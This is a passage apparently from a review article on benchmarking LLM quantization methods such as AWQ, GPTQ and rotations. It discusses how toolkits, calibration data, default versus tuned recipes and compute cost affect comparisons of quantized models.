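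LLMC measures perplexity itself, but Gong and colleagues ran their accuracy tests in a separate harness, OpenCompass, with LightLLM as the inference engine. Two teams could therefore produce identical quantized models with LLMC and still publish different accuracies if they used different harnesses or engines.

Even when all methods share a calibration text, the choice of text can change how they compare. On LLaMA-2-7B with 3-bit weights, Gong and colleagues measured WikiText-2 perplexities of 6.24 for AWQ and 6.33 for GPTQ after calibration on the Pile. After calibration on WikiText-2, the two were almost level, at 6.14 and 6.13.

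A toolkit can also change the method it implements. Gong and colleagues noticed that AWQ normally clips both ends of the weight range equally, even when the quantization grid is asymmetric. When they matched the clipping to the grid, the average accuracy of a 2-bit LLaMA-2-70B rose from 32.8% to 75.3%. A reader who sees "AWQ" in a table therefore needs to know which version produced the score.

LLM Compressor puts models from several methods into a form that vLLM can run, so a team can compare them on the same engine, but it leaves most of the recipe to the user. Li, Zhao and colleagues found a less visible mismatch between the two programs. LLM Compressor chooses the integers for 16-bit scales, but vLLM's W4A8 kernel then rounds those scales to FP8. When they ran GPTQ with the rounded scales, Qwen3.5-9B gained 5.3 points, but three other models lost accuracy.

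NVIDIA's toolkit, ModelOpt, keeps a separate handwritten recipe for each of 28 models, including which layers to leave in 16 bits, so it has no single default to test. Toolkits also lag behind new architectures. LLM Compressor, for example, didn't support calibration on Qwen3-Next until three weeks after the model's release.

### Common protocols so far

Several studies from 2026 tested many quantized models under one protocol. *Quantization Degradation in Large Language Models* (2026) ran RTN, AWQ and SpQR on the same six models at 4 and 3 bits, and GPTQ on those and four others, for 76 combinations in all. It compares AWQ with SpQR directly, which the early papers did not do. *Measuring the Microtask Eligibility Gap* (2026) fixed its protocol in advance and scored 12 models quantized to 4 bits with RTN, GPTQ or AWQ. The ranking of the methods changed with the task and the size of the model,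 and at 8B they all scored close to the unquantized model.

Each of these studies used its own protocol, so readers can compare methods within a study but can't pool scores across studies. Related work has the same problem. *A Target-Centric Survey of Quantization-Aware Training* (2026), which covers methods that train a model to tolerate quantization, finds relatively standard benchmarks for image classifiers and older text encoders but large gaps in how researchers test LLMs, especially on reasoning and deployment.

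### Cost, defaults and short shelf life

The full design is hard to run on the largest models, mainly because a laboratory needs a cluster that can hold the unquantized model and must build 30 versions of a model with 405 billion weights. Scoring is a smaller obstacle. At the speeds that Kurtić and colleagues measured on sixteen H100 GPUs, testing one 4-bit Llama-3.1-405B takes about 12 GPU-hours. Thirty models and two baseline runs would take about 410 GPU-hours, or roughly $1,200 at their 2024 prices. Longer tests would add to that total. Kurtić and colleagues skipped RULER, a test of long documents, at 405B because it needed too much compute for their cluster.

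A smaller design would keep only the matched recipe and use three calibration samples per method, for six models in total. The smallest detectable gap on MMLU would rise only from 0.92 to about 1.0 points before any correction, but the study could no longer show what the defaults or the best settings achieve.

Reporting only default or only tuned results can hide a large difference between them. On Qwen3.5-9B at W4A8, Li, Zhao and colleagues found that default GPTQ and AWQ lost 17 to 18 points from an unquantized score of 74.2, while the recipe their agent found scored 72.3. W4A8 is therefore a poor choice for this model with the default settings, but usable for someone who can spend 64 GPU-hours on tuning. If the ranking of two methods also reverses between default and tuned settings, the paper should report that.

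Even a careful ranking may not hold for another model or format. On Qwen3.5-9B, AWQ beat GPTQ by 5.1 points at 4 bits but lost by 12.3 at 3 bits, where both scored too low (15.5 and about 28) for the ranking to matter much in practice. Rotations recovered 9.9 points on the same model at W4A8 with integer weights. But in the 4-bit microscaling format, Zhang and colleagues found that two rotation methods scored 65.5 and 64.4 on Llama-3.1-8B, below plain rounding at 70.1.

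New models arrive faster than anyone can run full comparisons. Li, Zhao and colleagues cite a count of more than 90 open-weight models with over 10 billion weights released between October 2025 and September 2026. They also tested whether a recipe could carry over, by fixing the pattern that five of their 12 searches had produced. At W4A16, the fixed recipe matched or beat the best public recipe on all four of their models, but at W3A16 on Qwen3.5-9B it scored 61.8, below the best public recipe's 65.2.

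A published comparison can therefore narrow the list of recipes to try, but it can't replace a test of the model to be deployed. *Inference for Reasoning Models* recommends testing the exact checkpoint with the same quantizer, calibration data, engine and tasks as in deployment.
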